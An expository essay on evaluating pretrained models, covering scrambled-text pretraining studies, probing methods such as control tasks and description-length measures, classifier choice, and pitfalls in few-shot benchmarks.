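Trained probes tend to show smaller gaps than these tests, partly because a probe with enough capacity can learn some of the grammar itself. For example, Sinha and colleagues' stronger probe identified 80 per cent of the grammatical links between words from the normal model's representations and 69 per cent from the scrambled model's. But the size of the gap varies between probes, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports one that recovered only 9 per cent of the links from the same scrambled model, compared with 82 per cent from BERT.

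The gap was 32 points on agreement with no fine-tuning and 3 points on MNLI after a lot of it, but this is limited evidence that fine-tuning closes the gap, because results from different tasks do not lie on one learning curve. Sinha and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data only in one supplementary analysis, using blocks of 64 to 10,000 examples. They measured how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the model's predictions. A model that learns the task quickly needs fewer bits. The normal model needed the fewest on every task. The gap was large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS, and on PAWS the normal model's advantage was largest at the start. They concluded that fine-tuning on large datasets with complex classifiers had "mostly nullified the impact of word order in the pre-trained representations".

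That is the thesis about washing out, and the people who stated it had good reason to believe it. But their measure gives one total for each model and task, so we can't tell from it how accurate either model was at 64 or 10,000 examples.

### What fine-tuning failed to supply

Ravishankar and colleagues thought the benchmark tasks were too easy, so they fine-tuned the same models on harder ones. Pretraining on scrambled text lowered scores by an average of only 1.75 points on two of these tasks, but by 8.1 points on six others.

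| Task | Normal | Scrambled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 1.9 |
| MultiRC (questions on a paragraph) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 1.6 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 4.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 5.2 |
| WinoGrande (what does a pronoun or blank refer to?) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 7.2 |
| CommitmentBank (is the writer committed to a claim?) | 88.2 | 79.7 | 8.5 |
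| Winograd schemas (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 10.6 |
| ReCoRD (fill a gap in a news summary) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 12.4 |

Their example of a Winograd schema is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who did the explaining, and the words without their order don't show that. On these schemas the scrambled model did no better than the model pretrained on randomly drawn words, which scored 65.1.

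The largest loss is on ReCoRD, which has about 100,000 training examples, whereas the Winograd task has only a few hundred. ReCoRD and WinoGrande exclude examples that a model could solve by word association, which probably explains more of the difference than dataset size does. Ravishankar and colleagues say that fine-tuning often cannot teach the order these tasks need. But they did not vary the amount of data either, so their results show only that fine-tuning did not teach it with the data available.

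Fine-tuning can teach a model language structure, but what the model learns can be narrow. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), a normally pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model learned through fine-tuning to apply grammatical transformations to sentences, but it did much worse on sentences that needed two transformations at once.

Some kinds of structure are also harder to replace than word order. Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022), in *Oolong*, reversed the experiment by fine-tuning normally pretrained models on altered English. Rearranging sentences to follow French or Japanese word order lowered scores slightly. Random order lowered them more, and another 15 million tokens of pretraining on the altered text reduced the damage. They then kept the original order but shuffled the table that assigns each token its starting vector, so that every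 word began with another word's meaning. Scores collapsed, and the same amount of extra pretraining did not restore them. This fits the scrambled RoBERTa's good results, since a model can still learn what words mean from shuffled sentences.

### Later attempts

No later study seems to have scrambled pretraining text and then plotted accuracy against the number of fine-tuning examples. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, change the text less drastically.

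Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, scrambled letters instead of words. They pretrained small BERT models on Wikipedia after alphabetically sorting either all the letters of each word or only the inner ones, which turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng". They then tested the models on GLUE, which contains most of the tasks in the first table, and performance fell less than they had expected. One likely reason is that sorting the inner letters makes only about 0.1 per cent of the words in a large British corpus indistinguishable from another word, so the model still receives nearly all the information in the text.

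*Beyond Repetition* (2025) varied only the order of a model's pretraining texts. In a model with 124 million parameters, pretraining on simplified texts before human-written ones led to scores 0.1 to 0.4 points higher after fine-tuning than pretraining on a random mixture, a gap that leaves little for fine-tuning to make up. The advantage disappeared at 256 million parameters.

Other researchers add structure instead of removing it, by training a model on artificial strings of matching brackets before any natural text. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models on about 33 million tokens of brackets and then 655 million of a natural language, and measured how much natural-language text the brackets saved. They ran their smallest models three times on each of 48 combinations of language, vocabulary and bracket type. In 22 of the combinations,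 the brackets helped in some runs and hurt in others. Only English benefited fairly reliably. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that training on brackets first left overall scores on a grammar test within about two points of the baseline. Twenty times as much ordinary text may well be enough to outweigh an early advantage from brackets, but neither study varied the amount of task data, so they offer only an analogy for how fine-tuning might wash out the effects of pretraining.

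### From millions of words to billions

Scrambling changes the kind of text a model learns from, but the quantity matters too. How much it matters again depends on the test. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the standard RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

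Probes for features such as parts of speech and grammatical links achieved, on average, 90 per cent of their possible improvement before 20 million words of pretraining. Results were similar on BLiMP, a grammar test that requires no further training. It contains pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measures how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. At 100 million words the score was within 9 points of human agreement, and the remaining billions of words added only 6 points.

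Then they fine-tuned the models on five tasks from SuperGLUE, the collection of harder tasks that Ravishankar and colleagues later used. Scores on most of these tasks rose fastest after 1 billion words of pretraining text and had not levelled off at 30 billion.

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues suspect that the extra billions of words supply everyday knowledge. Performance on a Winograd-style pronoun probe, which depends on such knowledge, also improved only after 1 billion words. However, their evidence above 1 billion words is thin, because it comes from a single model that trained on news and web pages as well as the books and Wikipedia text the smaller models had. They also point out that in experiments with T5, a Google language model, pretraining on 500 million words worked about as well as pretraining on 34 billion when the number of training steps was the same and the smaller text was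 repeated. More text does not teach all of grammar either. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) found that a model was still well below chance on some of BLiMP's sentence pairs after 10 billion tokens.

The SuperGLUE training sets are small: CommitmentBank has 250 examples, COPA 400, RTE and WiC a few thousand each, and BoolQ about 9,400. Differences between pretrained models should show at that scale, and they do, which appears to support the thesis. But CommitmentBank, the smallest set, is the only task whose scores may have levelled off by 30 billion words, although the sizes alone would suggest the opposite.

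There is another possible explanation for the rising scores, and if it is right, more labels might not remove the gap. Each COPA question depends on a different everyday fact, such as what happens to a glass when someone drops it. A thousand questions about other facts would not supply that one. The grower's bench photographs had the same problem, since they did not show how leaves look against wet soil.

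It is hard to find out by testing the models on fewer examples. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report of a contest to pretrain models on about as much text as a child hears, describes baseline models that often scored no better than chance on these tasks when given few or no examples in the prompt. The organisers switched to fine-tuning because the scores did not distinguish the models.

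### Knowing a feature and using it

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues suggested that SuperGLUE scores also rise late because a model may represent a grammatical feature long before it relies on that feature in a new task. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues had tested this idea on the same family of models in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). Of these language experiments, theirs comes closest to directly testing the thesis, because they varied the fine-tuning examples as well as the pretraining.

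Warstadt and colleagues built training sets of about 10,000 sentences in which two rules gave the same labels. In one task, the label was 1 if the main verb was in the "-ing" form, as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice purr". Every sentence with label 1 also contained the word "the", and no other sentence did. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly by learning the verb rule or by detecting "the". They then tested each model on sentences where the two rules disagreed. They did this for 20 pairs of rules, after checking that each model could learn the grammatical rule when nothing competed with it. Nearly all could, and the exceptions were among the models with the least pretraining.

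In further runs, they replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining | Deciding examples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | few or none |

When no fine-tuning examples distinguished the grammatical rule from the superficial one, only the model pretrained on 30 billion words showed any consistent preference for the grammatical rule, and even that model often followed the superficial one. When 100 examples did, models pretrained on 10 million words were also shifting to the grammatical rule. The extra pretraining had about the same effect as dozens of these examples, and adding them removed much of the difference between the models.

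Only 100 of the 10,000 fine-tuning sentences gave a model reason to prefer one rule, because the remaining 9,900 fit both rules. Adding more ambiguous sentences would presumably have left the models as far apart as before. The models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched rules, and Warstadt and colleagues did not test whether more than 100 deciding examples would have been enough.

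## When does the classifier, not the representation, solve the task?

A probe can learn part of its task from its training labels, so a high score is not always evidence of a good representation. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed how much a probe can learn this way by training probes on representations from an untrained network.

They pretrained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and carry forward a running summary, on up to 63 million sentences. The pretraining tasks included translating into German and predicting the next word. A pair of next-word predictors, one reading forwards and the other backwards, did best. As a control, they froze an LSTM with random weights.

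They trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on top of each frozen network to label every word in a sentence. Part-of-speech tagging uses 45 labels, such as plural noun. Supertagging uses 1,327 labels, each describing how a word combines with its neighbours, so it requires far more grammatical information. The baseline gives each word the tag it had most often in the training labels. The table shows accuracy for the first layer of each network.

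| Labelled sentences | Parts of speech: random | Pretrained | Baseline | Supertags: random | Pretrained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 40,000) | 93.8 | 96.7 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the labels, the random network came within 3 points of the pretrained one on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. With 1 per cent of the labels, the gaps grew to 20 and 22 points. Even at its best layer, the random network then scored below every pretrained network and the baseline, though it was only 0.3 points below the baseline on supertags.

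The amount of labelled data also changed which network came out ahead. With all the labels, the random network beat a forward-only predictor pretrained on 63 million sentences, by 85.4 to 84.9 on supertags. With 1 per cent, the forward predictor won by 14 points. (It sees only the words to the left of the one being tagged, which probably held it back when labels were plentiful.)

Zhang and Bowman proposed that the classifier trained on the random network was memorising word configurations. Random weights scramble the information in a sentence but preserve most of it, so a word's vector still depends consistently on the word and its neighbours. With 40,000 labelled sentences, a large classifier can learn to recognise particular configurations and store the tag for each. With 400, most of the configurations in the test set are missing from its training data.

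To test this, they trained classifiers to take one word's vector and name a word a few positions away. The random network beat every pretrained network, so it kept more of the information that memorising requires. The pretrained networks tagged better despite keeping less of it. This test shows that the classifier could have memorised, but not that it did, so the collapse at 1 per cent is stronger evidence.

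### The limiting case

Suppose the classifier could fit any function and had unlimited labels. The outcome follows from a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information measures how far seeing *Z* reduces uncertainty about a label *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing *Z*. If a network computes its representation *φ*(*X*) from the input *X* alone, then

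*I*(*Y*; *φ*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

Processing the grower's photographs can lose information about the diseases but cannot add any. With an unlimited classifier and unlimited labels, no network's representation would therefore outperform the raw pixels.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, assuming that BERT never gives two words in different contexts exactly the same vector. Under that assumption, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. The same reasoning applies to any network that keeps sentences distinct, including one pretrained on scrambled text or, typically, one with random weights, so the vectors of all these networks hold the same amount of information about grammar.

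Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compare information in a representation to an intercepted encrypted message. The message contains the enemy's plan, but decoding it may take an impossible amount of computation. Mutual information doesn't account for that computation or for the number of labelled examples a classifier would need.

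### A ranking that depends on the number of labels

Whitney and colleagues built an example in which the better representation changes with the number of labels. Each input is a string of *d* bits. A secret pattern selects some of the positions, and the label is 1 if the selected bits contain an odd number of ones. There are two representations to choose from:

- **A noisy copy of the label**, which is wrong with a fixed probability, say 10 per cent.
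- **The raw bits**, unprocessed.

The noisy copy gives 90 per cent accuracy almost immediately and can never give more. The raw bits are useless at first, but each labelled example is an equation about the secret pattern. Take *d* = 3, with examples 110, 011 and 111 labelled 1, 1 and 0. Write *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>3</sub> for whether the pattern selects each position, and count in odd and even:

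- *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> is odd.
- *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> is odd.
- *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> is even.

Comparing the top and bottom lines gives *s*<sub>3</sub> = 1. The middle line then gives *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and the top line gives *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1. The pattern selects the outer two positions, and every future prediction will be right.

In general the learner needs *d* examples, none of which is a combination of the others. With *d* = 100 and randomly drawn inputs, its accuracy after 50 examples is 50 per cent, no better than guessing. After 110 examples, it has about a 99.9 per cent chance of having found the pattern. The noisy label is therefore 40 points more accurate than the learner at 50 examples and 10 points less accurate at 110.

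The result also depends on the classifier. The learner above solves equations, which a linear probe cannot do. If the pattern selects many positions, a linear probe on the raw bits does little better than guessing however many examples it gets, so the noisy copy always gives higher accuracy.

Whitney and colleagues found similar reversals in real data. They compared three representations of handwritten digits: features from a network pretrained on small colour photographs, the raw pixels, and a compressed code from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the right answer on new digits.

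| Representation | Loss, 60 labels | Loss, 31,936 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Features pretrained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 |
| Autoencoder's code | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The autoencoder's code performs best of the three with 60 labels and worst with 31,936. All three perform poorly with 60 labels, so a researcher who compared them only at that size would have been choosing among poor options.

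### Control tasks

One remedy is to measure how much a probe can do by memory alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones. The word then keeps that tag wherever it appears, so "run" might always be an adjective. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, and a probe can get them right only by memorising. Their measure is

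selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied it to part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a pretrained LSTM language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task, so most of the extra capacity had gone into memorization. Training on fewer sentences also made the part-of-speech probes more selective, which fits Zhang and Bowman's result. Dropout, the usual precaution, switches off random units during training, but it mostly did not make the probes more selective.

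Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network, the probe's accuracy was 96.3, close to that on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read word identity more easily from the first layer and the untrained network than from the second layer, and that they rely on it there.

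Deciding how much accuracy to give up for selectivity takes judgement. In finding which word each word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent accuracy and a simpler one 89.0, but the more accurate probe had a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it did better on random labels than on real ones. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe may miss some information about sentence structure. A control task also needs units that recur, as words do. The grower's photographs have no obvious equivalent, because each appears only once.

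### Counting bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that reflects how hard it is for a probe to predict the labels from the representations. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels from a sender who has both the representations and the labels to a receiver who has only the representations. Sinha and colleagues used the same kind of measure on models pretrained on scrambled text.

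The online version of the code works in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels with no model. With 45 possible tags, each costs log<sub>2</sub> 45, or about 5.5 bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave 0.99 costs about 0.01.
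4. They retrain on everything sent and repeat, with blocks that roughly double in size.

For *K* classes and a first block of *t*<sub>1</sub> labels, the total is

*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(labels in block *i* + 1 | their representations)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A representation that lets the probe learn quickly has a short code, because only the early blocks are expensive. In effect, the code adds up the loss along the whole learning curve.

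The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

*L* = KL(*β* ‖ *α*) − E<sub>*θ*∼*β*</sub> [ Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(label | representation) ]

Here *α* is a prior over the probe's weights *θ*, fixed in advance, and *β* is the distribution over *θ* learned from the labels. KL(*β* ‖ *α*) measures how far *β* is from *α*, and is the code length of the probe. The remaining term is the code length of the labels given the probe.

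The two versions agreed closely when Voita and Titov ran them on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's word vectors, the layer before any context is processed, where the probe scored 93.7 per cent on real tags and 96.3 on random ones. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was always shorter for the real tags.

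The code's advantage over accuracy looks smaller in comparisons between pretrained and random networks. In labelling parts of speech, a version of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors scored 95.7 per cent, against 97.8 for the trained one, and its code was 53 per cent longer. But it also made almost twice as many errors, so the gap in accuracy looks small partly because both scores are close to 100 per cent.

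Description length still depends on some of the researcher's choices. In the variational version, a researcher can make almost any probe look simple by choosing a suitable prior. In both versions, the result also depends on the number of labels encoded. Whitney and colleagues found that ELMo's word vectors had the shortest code with 461 labels, but that the first layer above them had the shortest by a wide margin with 474,838.

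### Fixing the target instead of the data

Whitney and colleagues therefore proposed to fix the performance the user needs and ask what it costs to reach. Let *L*(*n*) be the expected loss of a probe trained on *n* labels, and *ε* the loss the user will accept. The *ε* sample complexity is the smallest number of labels that suffices:

*ε*SC = min { *n* : *L*(*n*) ≤ *ε* }

Surplus description length adds up the loss in excess of the target along the way:

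SDL = Σ<sub>*n*</sub> max(0, *L*(*n*) − *ε*)

Newell and Deng's utility is also based on how many labels are needed to reach a given accuracy. For the digits, with *ε* = 0.1, the pretrained features needed 3,395 labels and the raw pixels needed 31,936. The autoencoder's code had not reached the target when the labels ran out, so its result is only "more than 31,936". With 60 labels available, the result is "more than 60" for all three, so the method does not rank them.

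The ranking no longer depends on how many labels are collected, but it can still depend on the target. In the parity example, the noisy label is the better choice for a target of 85 per cent accuracy, which it reaches almost at once. It never reaches 95 per cent, so the raw bits are better for that target. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting *ε* to the loss of a large model trained on the full raw data, which guarantees that the target is attainable. For a practical system, the target should be part of the specification, so the grower would have to say how many missed cases of blight are tolerable. Both measures also depend on the choice of probe and how it is trained, which remains open.

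Lower bounds can also leave a comparison unsettled. The surplus description length was 1,837 for the pixels and "more than 1,705" for the autoencoder's code, so either could be better.

### The case for powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject the idea that a probe should be simple. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation holds, any probe gives a lower bound:

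*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*<sub>*q*</sub>(*T* | *R*)

*T* is the linguistic label, *R* the representation and *H*<sub>*q*</sub> the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound, which is why researchers should use the best probe available. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false choice, because a probe can learn the task from *R* only if *R* holds the information.

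They also object to control tasks, which give each word a random tag that never varies with context. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic problem ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so probes that memorise badly score higher on selectivity, even though memorising is a large part of knowing a language. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two positions are more similar than they seem, because randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent as controls.

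Pimentel and colleagues applied their own advice to eleven languages, training 50 networks for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT yielded more information about part-of-speech tags than fastText in only five of the languages. The gain was 4.4 per cent of the total uncertainty in English and −4.2 per cent in Turkish.

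A negative gain is impossible in theory, since BERT's vectors determine the words. It arose because even the strongest probes, trained on finite data, could not extract all the information in the vectors. The experiment was meant to measure how much information was present, but it partly measured how easy that information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that the field properly define "ease of extraction". Their argument is sound for the question they pose, but a grower with 500 leaves wants to know how much a classifier can learn from those leaves, and that depends on ease of extraction.

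A powerful probe can be misleading when the question is what a representation makes accessible. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) studied networks that represent arrangements of atoms. It removed from the representations everything that a linear model could predict from chemical composition, then tested whether probes could recover average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe explained none of the variation in mass. Boosted decision trees, a much more flexible method, explained 68 to 95 per cent of it by rebuilding the target from non-linear traces left after the removal.

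Simple probes can fail in the opposite way, by missing information that a representation contains. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can miss factors that are encoded linearly when many of them share the same dimensions. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) showed that judging by the simplest probes alone ranks representations that merely identify the word, even random vectors, above BERT. The word alone is often enough to predict a part-of-speech tag, since looking up each word's usual tag is right 86 per cent of the time in English.

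They propose training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity, so that a representation is judged better only if its probes are more accurate across the whole range of complexity. They also recommend harder tasks, such as working out the full grammatical tree of a sentence. On that task, BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40 on a combined measure of accuracy and simplicity. Marathi, which had the fewest training sentences, was the exception, with BERT at 0.25 and fastText at 0.27.

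A probe with limited capacity can still learn shortcuts. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained five kinds of probe, three of them linear, to grade essays by language learners. On essays from the same nine collections as the training data, the probes' average agreement with human grades was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. On a collection held out of training, it was 0.38, barely above a baseline that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words. The probes had apparently learned which topics and languages went with which grades, and the linear probes were no less prone to this than the others.

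### Full fine-tuning as the largest classifier

A probe works on a frozen representation, so even a probe with unlimited capacity cannot recover what the representation has dropped, such as colour. Full fine-tuning removes this limit because the whole network becomes the classifier and its input is the photograph itself.

Seen this way, two pretrained models of the same design are the same classifier with different starting weights. They can fit the same functions from the same raw pixels, so neither has a permanent information advantage. That fits Das and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning removed nearly all of the lead the farm model had under a linear probe. In practice, fine-tuning often uses only part of the classifier's capacity, because the weights stay close to their starting point.

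Researchers now use many classifiers between these extremes. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) studies attentive probes, which learn how much weight to give each part of an image. It compares them with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them.

The choice of classifier can change the ranking of pretrained models. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models on satellite and aerial images. Their simplest classifier learns no weights and labels an image by a vote among its five nearest neighbours in the training set. Replacing it with a linear probe raised scores by 15.3 points on average and reordered the models. Kendall's *τ* between the two rankings was 0.60, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, so about one pair of models in five swapped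 order.

In a smaller test on ten models, they compared the ranking with frozen weights to the rankings after LoRA and after full fine-tuning. The agreement was 0.82 after LoRA, or roughly 4 swapped pairs out of 45, and 0.69 after full fine-tuning, which can change the network more, or roughly 7 swapped pairs. Some of the swaps are surely noise, since on a single dataset the confidence intervals of any two of the ten best classification models overlapped 73 per cent of the time. The swaps also don't prove that the models' scores converged, because models can change places and remain far apart.

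The ranking can also stay almost the same when the classifier changes. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared models pretrained on DNA sequences. For eleven of them, it replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.964. Spearman's measure usually gives higher figures than Kendall's. Both classifiers learn weights from the labels, so this change was probably milder than switching from nearest neighbours to a linear probe.

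In one case a stronger classifier widened the gap between models. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested whether probes on frozen vision models can handle new combinations of familiar visual properties. Two of the models were ResNet-50s, one pretrained on ImageNet's labels and the other without labels, by a method called DINO. After training on 93 per cent of the combinations, a linear probe scored 79 per cent on the ImageNet model and 80 on the DINO model, while a probe with two hidden layers scored 82 and 92.

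With its extra capacity, the probe could use information in the DINO network's representation that no linear classifier could, but it gained little from the ImageNet network's. Unlike full fine-tuning, a probe on a frozen ResNet-50 cannot go back to the raw image for what the representation lacks, so the larger gain with DINO came from information already in its representation.

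## How should few-shot tests be run so that they measure pretraining?

Few-shot tests are the obvious way to compare pretrained models, but their scores also depend on how closely the pretraining images resembled the test images, how the researchers adapted the model and chose its settings, and which examples they happened to draw. Each of these can change a score by more than the difference between the scores of two good pretrained models.

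### What happens in an episode

Few-shot image scores are usually averages over hundreds of small tasks called episodes. For a 5-way 1-shot episode on leaf photographs, a program picks 5 diseases at random from a larger collection. It then picks one labelled photograph of each for the support set and typically 15 more of each for the query set. The model adapts to the 5 support photographs and labels the 75 query photographs, and its accuracy is the episode's score. The program then restores the pretrained weights before drawing a new episode, so nothing learned in one episode carries over to the next.

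Standard benchmarks keep the test classes out of pretraining. In miniImageNet, which has 100 of ImageNet's categories, researchers train on 64 categories, use 16 to choose settings and draw the test episodes from the remaining 20. The network still trains on the same kind of photograph as it is tested on, often of similar things.

### Pretraining on other classes from the same domain

Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured how much that similarity helps. They used eight datasets: two of everyday photographs, one of medical scans and five of handwritten characters, historical symbols or music notation. They ran three well-known few-shot network designs on tasks with 5 or 20 classes and 1, 5 or 10 examples of each, and prepared the networks in three ways:

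- **No pretraining.** The network trains only on the support set of the episode.
- **In-domain pretraining.** The network first trains on labelled images of other classes from the same dataset.
- **Out-of-domain pretraining.** The network first trains on one of the other datasets.

Each experiment had 4,000 test episodes and was repeated five times with different random seeds. In-domain pretraining added 33.41 points on average to the accuracy of a network with no pretraining, and out-of-domain pretraining added 23.75. A grower with no labelled photographs of other leaf diseases would not get the extra 9.66 points, so a benchmark that includes them overstates the gain that grower can expect.

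Galan-Cuenca and colleagues explain the difference with a relation from the theory of domain adaptation:

*R*<sub>target</sub> ≲ *R*<sub>source</sub> + ½*D* + *λ*

*R*<sub>target</sub> is the expected error on the new tasks and *R*<sub>source</sub> the error on tasks drawn from the pretraining data. *D* measures how different the two sets of images look in the network's representation, and *λ* is the error that remains even for the predictor that suits both sets best. Pretraining on the same dataset keeps *D* small. (The theory was built for ordinary classification, so here the relation is a guide and not a proven bound.)

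The 9.66 points are an average over very different cases. On the two sets of everyday photographs the gap was only 2 to 3 points, while on the characters, symbols and music in-domain pretraining added 37 to 46 points and always led clearly. The average also compares the target's own domain with a typical other dataset, not with the best one. On Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets, in-domain pretraining gave 61.7 per cent in 20-way 5-shot tasks. Out-of-domain pretraining gave anything from 45.5 to 72.6 per cent depending on the source, so the best outside source beat Omniglot itself. That source may well have been another set of handwritten characters, in which case "out-of-domain" is a generous name for it. (The second decimals mean little. The paper's separate averages for 5-way and 20-way tasks, 23.64 and 10 points, are both below the overall 23.75, so the averages must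 cover different sets of tasks.)

Domain overlap can also hide the benefit of fine-tuning, so a researcher who tests only in-domain might conclude that a frozen representation is enough. After out-of-domain pretraining, fine-tuning on the support set raised accuracy by an average of 7.69 points. The gain grew from 3.80 points with one example per class to 10.15 with ten. After in-domain pretraining, the average gain was 1.37 points, and fine-tuning with one example per class lowered accuracy slightly.

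### Is it the method or the representation?

When a new few-shot method beats an old one, the gain may come from the method or from a better underlying network. For several years most research focused on methods, especially meta-learning, which trains a network on simulated episodes to make it better at learning from few examples. In *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) tried a simpler approach, pretraining a network on ordinary image classification and then fine-tuning it on each support set.

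On miniImageNet with five examples per class, the baseline from Dhillon and colleagues scored 78.2 per cent, against 78.6 for the best specialised method in their comparison. On tiered-ImageNet, a larger benchmark, it scored 85.6 against 81.6. With one example per class on miniImageNet, it scored lower, at 57.7 against 62.6. A variant scored 65.7 per cent on that test, but it also trained on the query photographs without their labels, pushing the network towards confident predictions. That is legitimate if the user has a batch of unlabelled photographs, but it means the model has learned from 80 images instead of 5. Dhillon and colleagues also used a larger network than most of the competing methods did, so part of the baseline's success probably came from the representation.

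In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted each of 25 trained networks in up to eight ways to separate the effect of training from that of the adaptation method. They used 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine image collections. The ranking of the networks hardly depended on the adaptation method. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights was nearly always the best method, even with one example per class, though earlier benchmark results had shown it overfitting badly on tiny support sets.

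Researchers have traced fine-tuning's bad reputation to unfair comparisons. In the original results, each method had its own pretrained network. Later papers gave their new methods a stronger network and copied the old fine-tuning scores. Earlier experiments also used a single learning rate for the whole network, although the new final layer needs a much higher one than the pretrained layers.

The ranking was not quite as stable as the paper's definition requires. A ResNet-50 trained on simulated ImageNet episodes scored slightly below a network called S2M2 under seven of the eight adaptation methods, but 1.5 points above it after full fine-tuning, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap. The 25 networks also differed by nearly 30 points from worst to best, which makes a stable ranking easy to get. When Lehmann and colleagues changed the classifier on satellite images, about one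 pair of models in five switched order, and many of their models were nearly tied.

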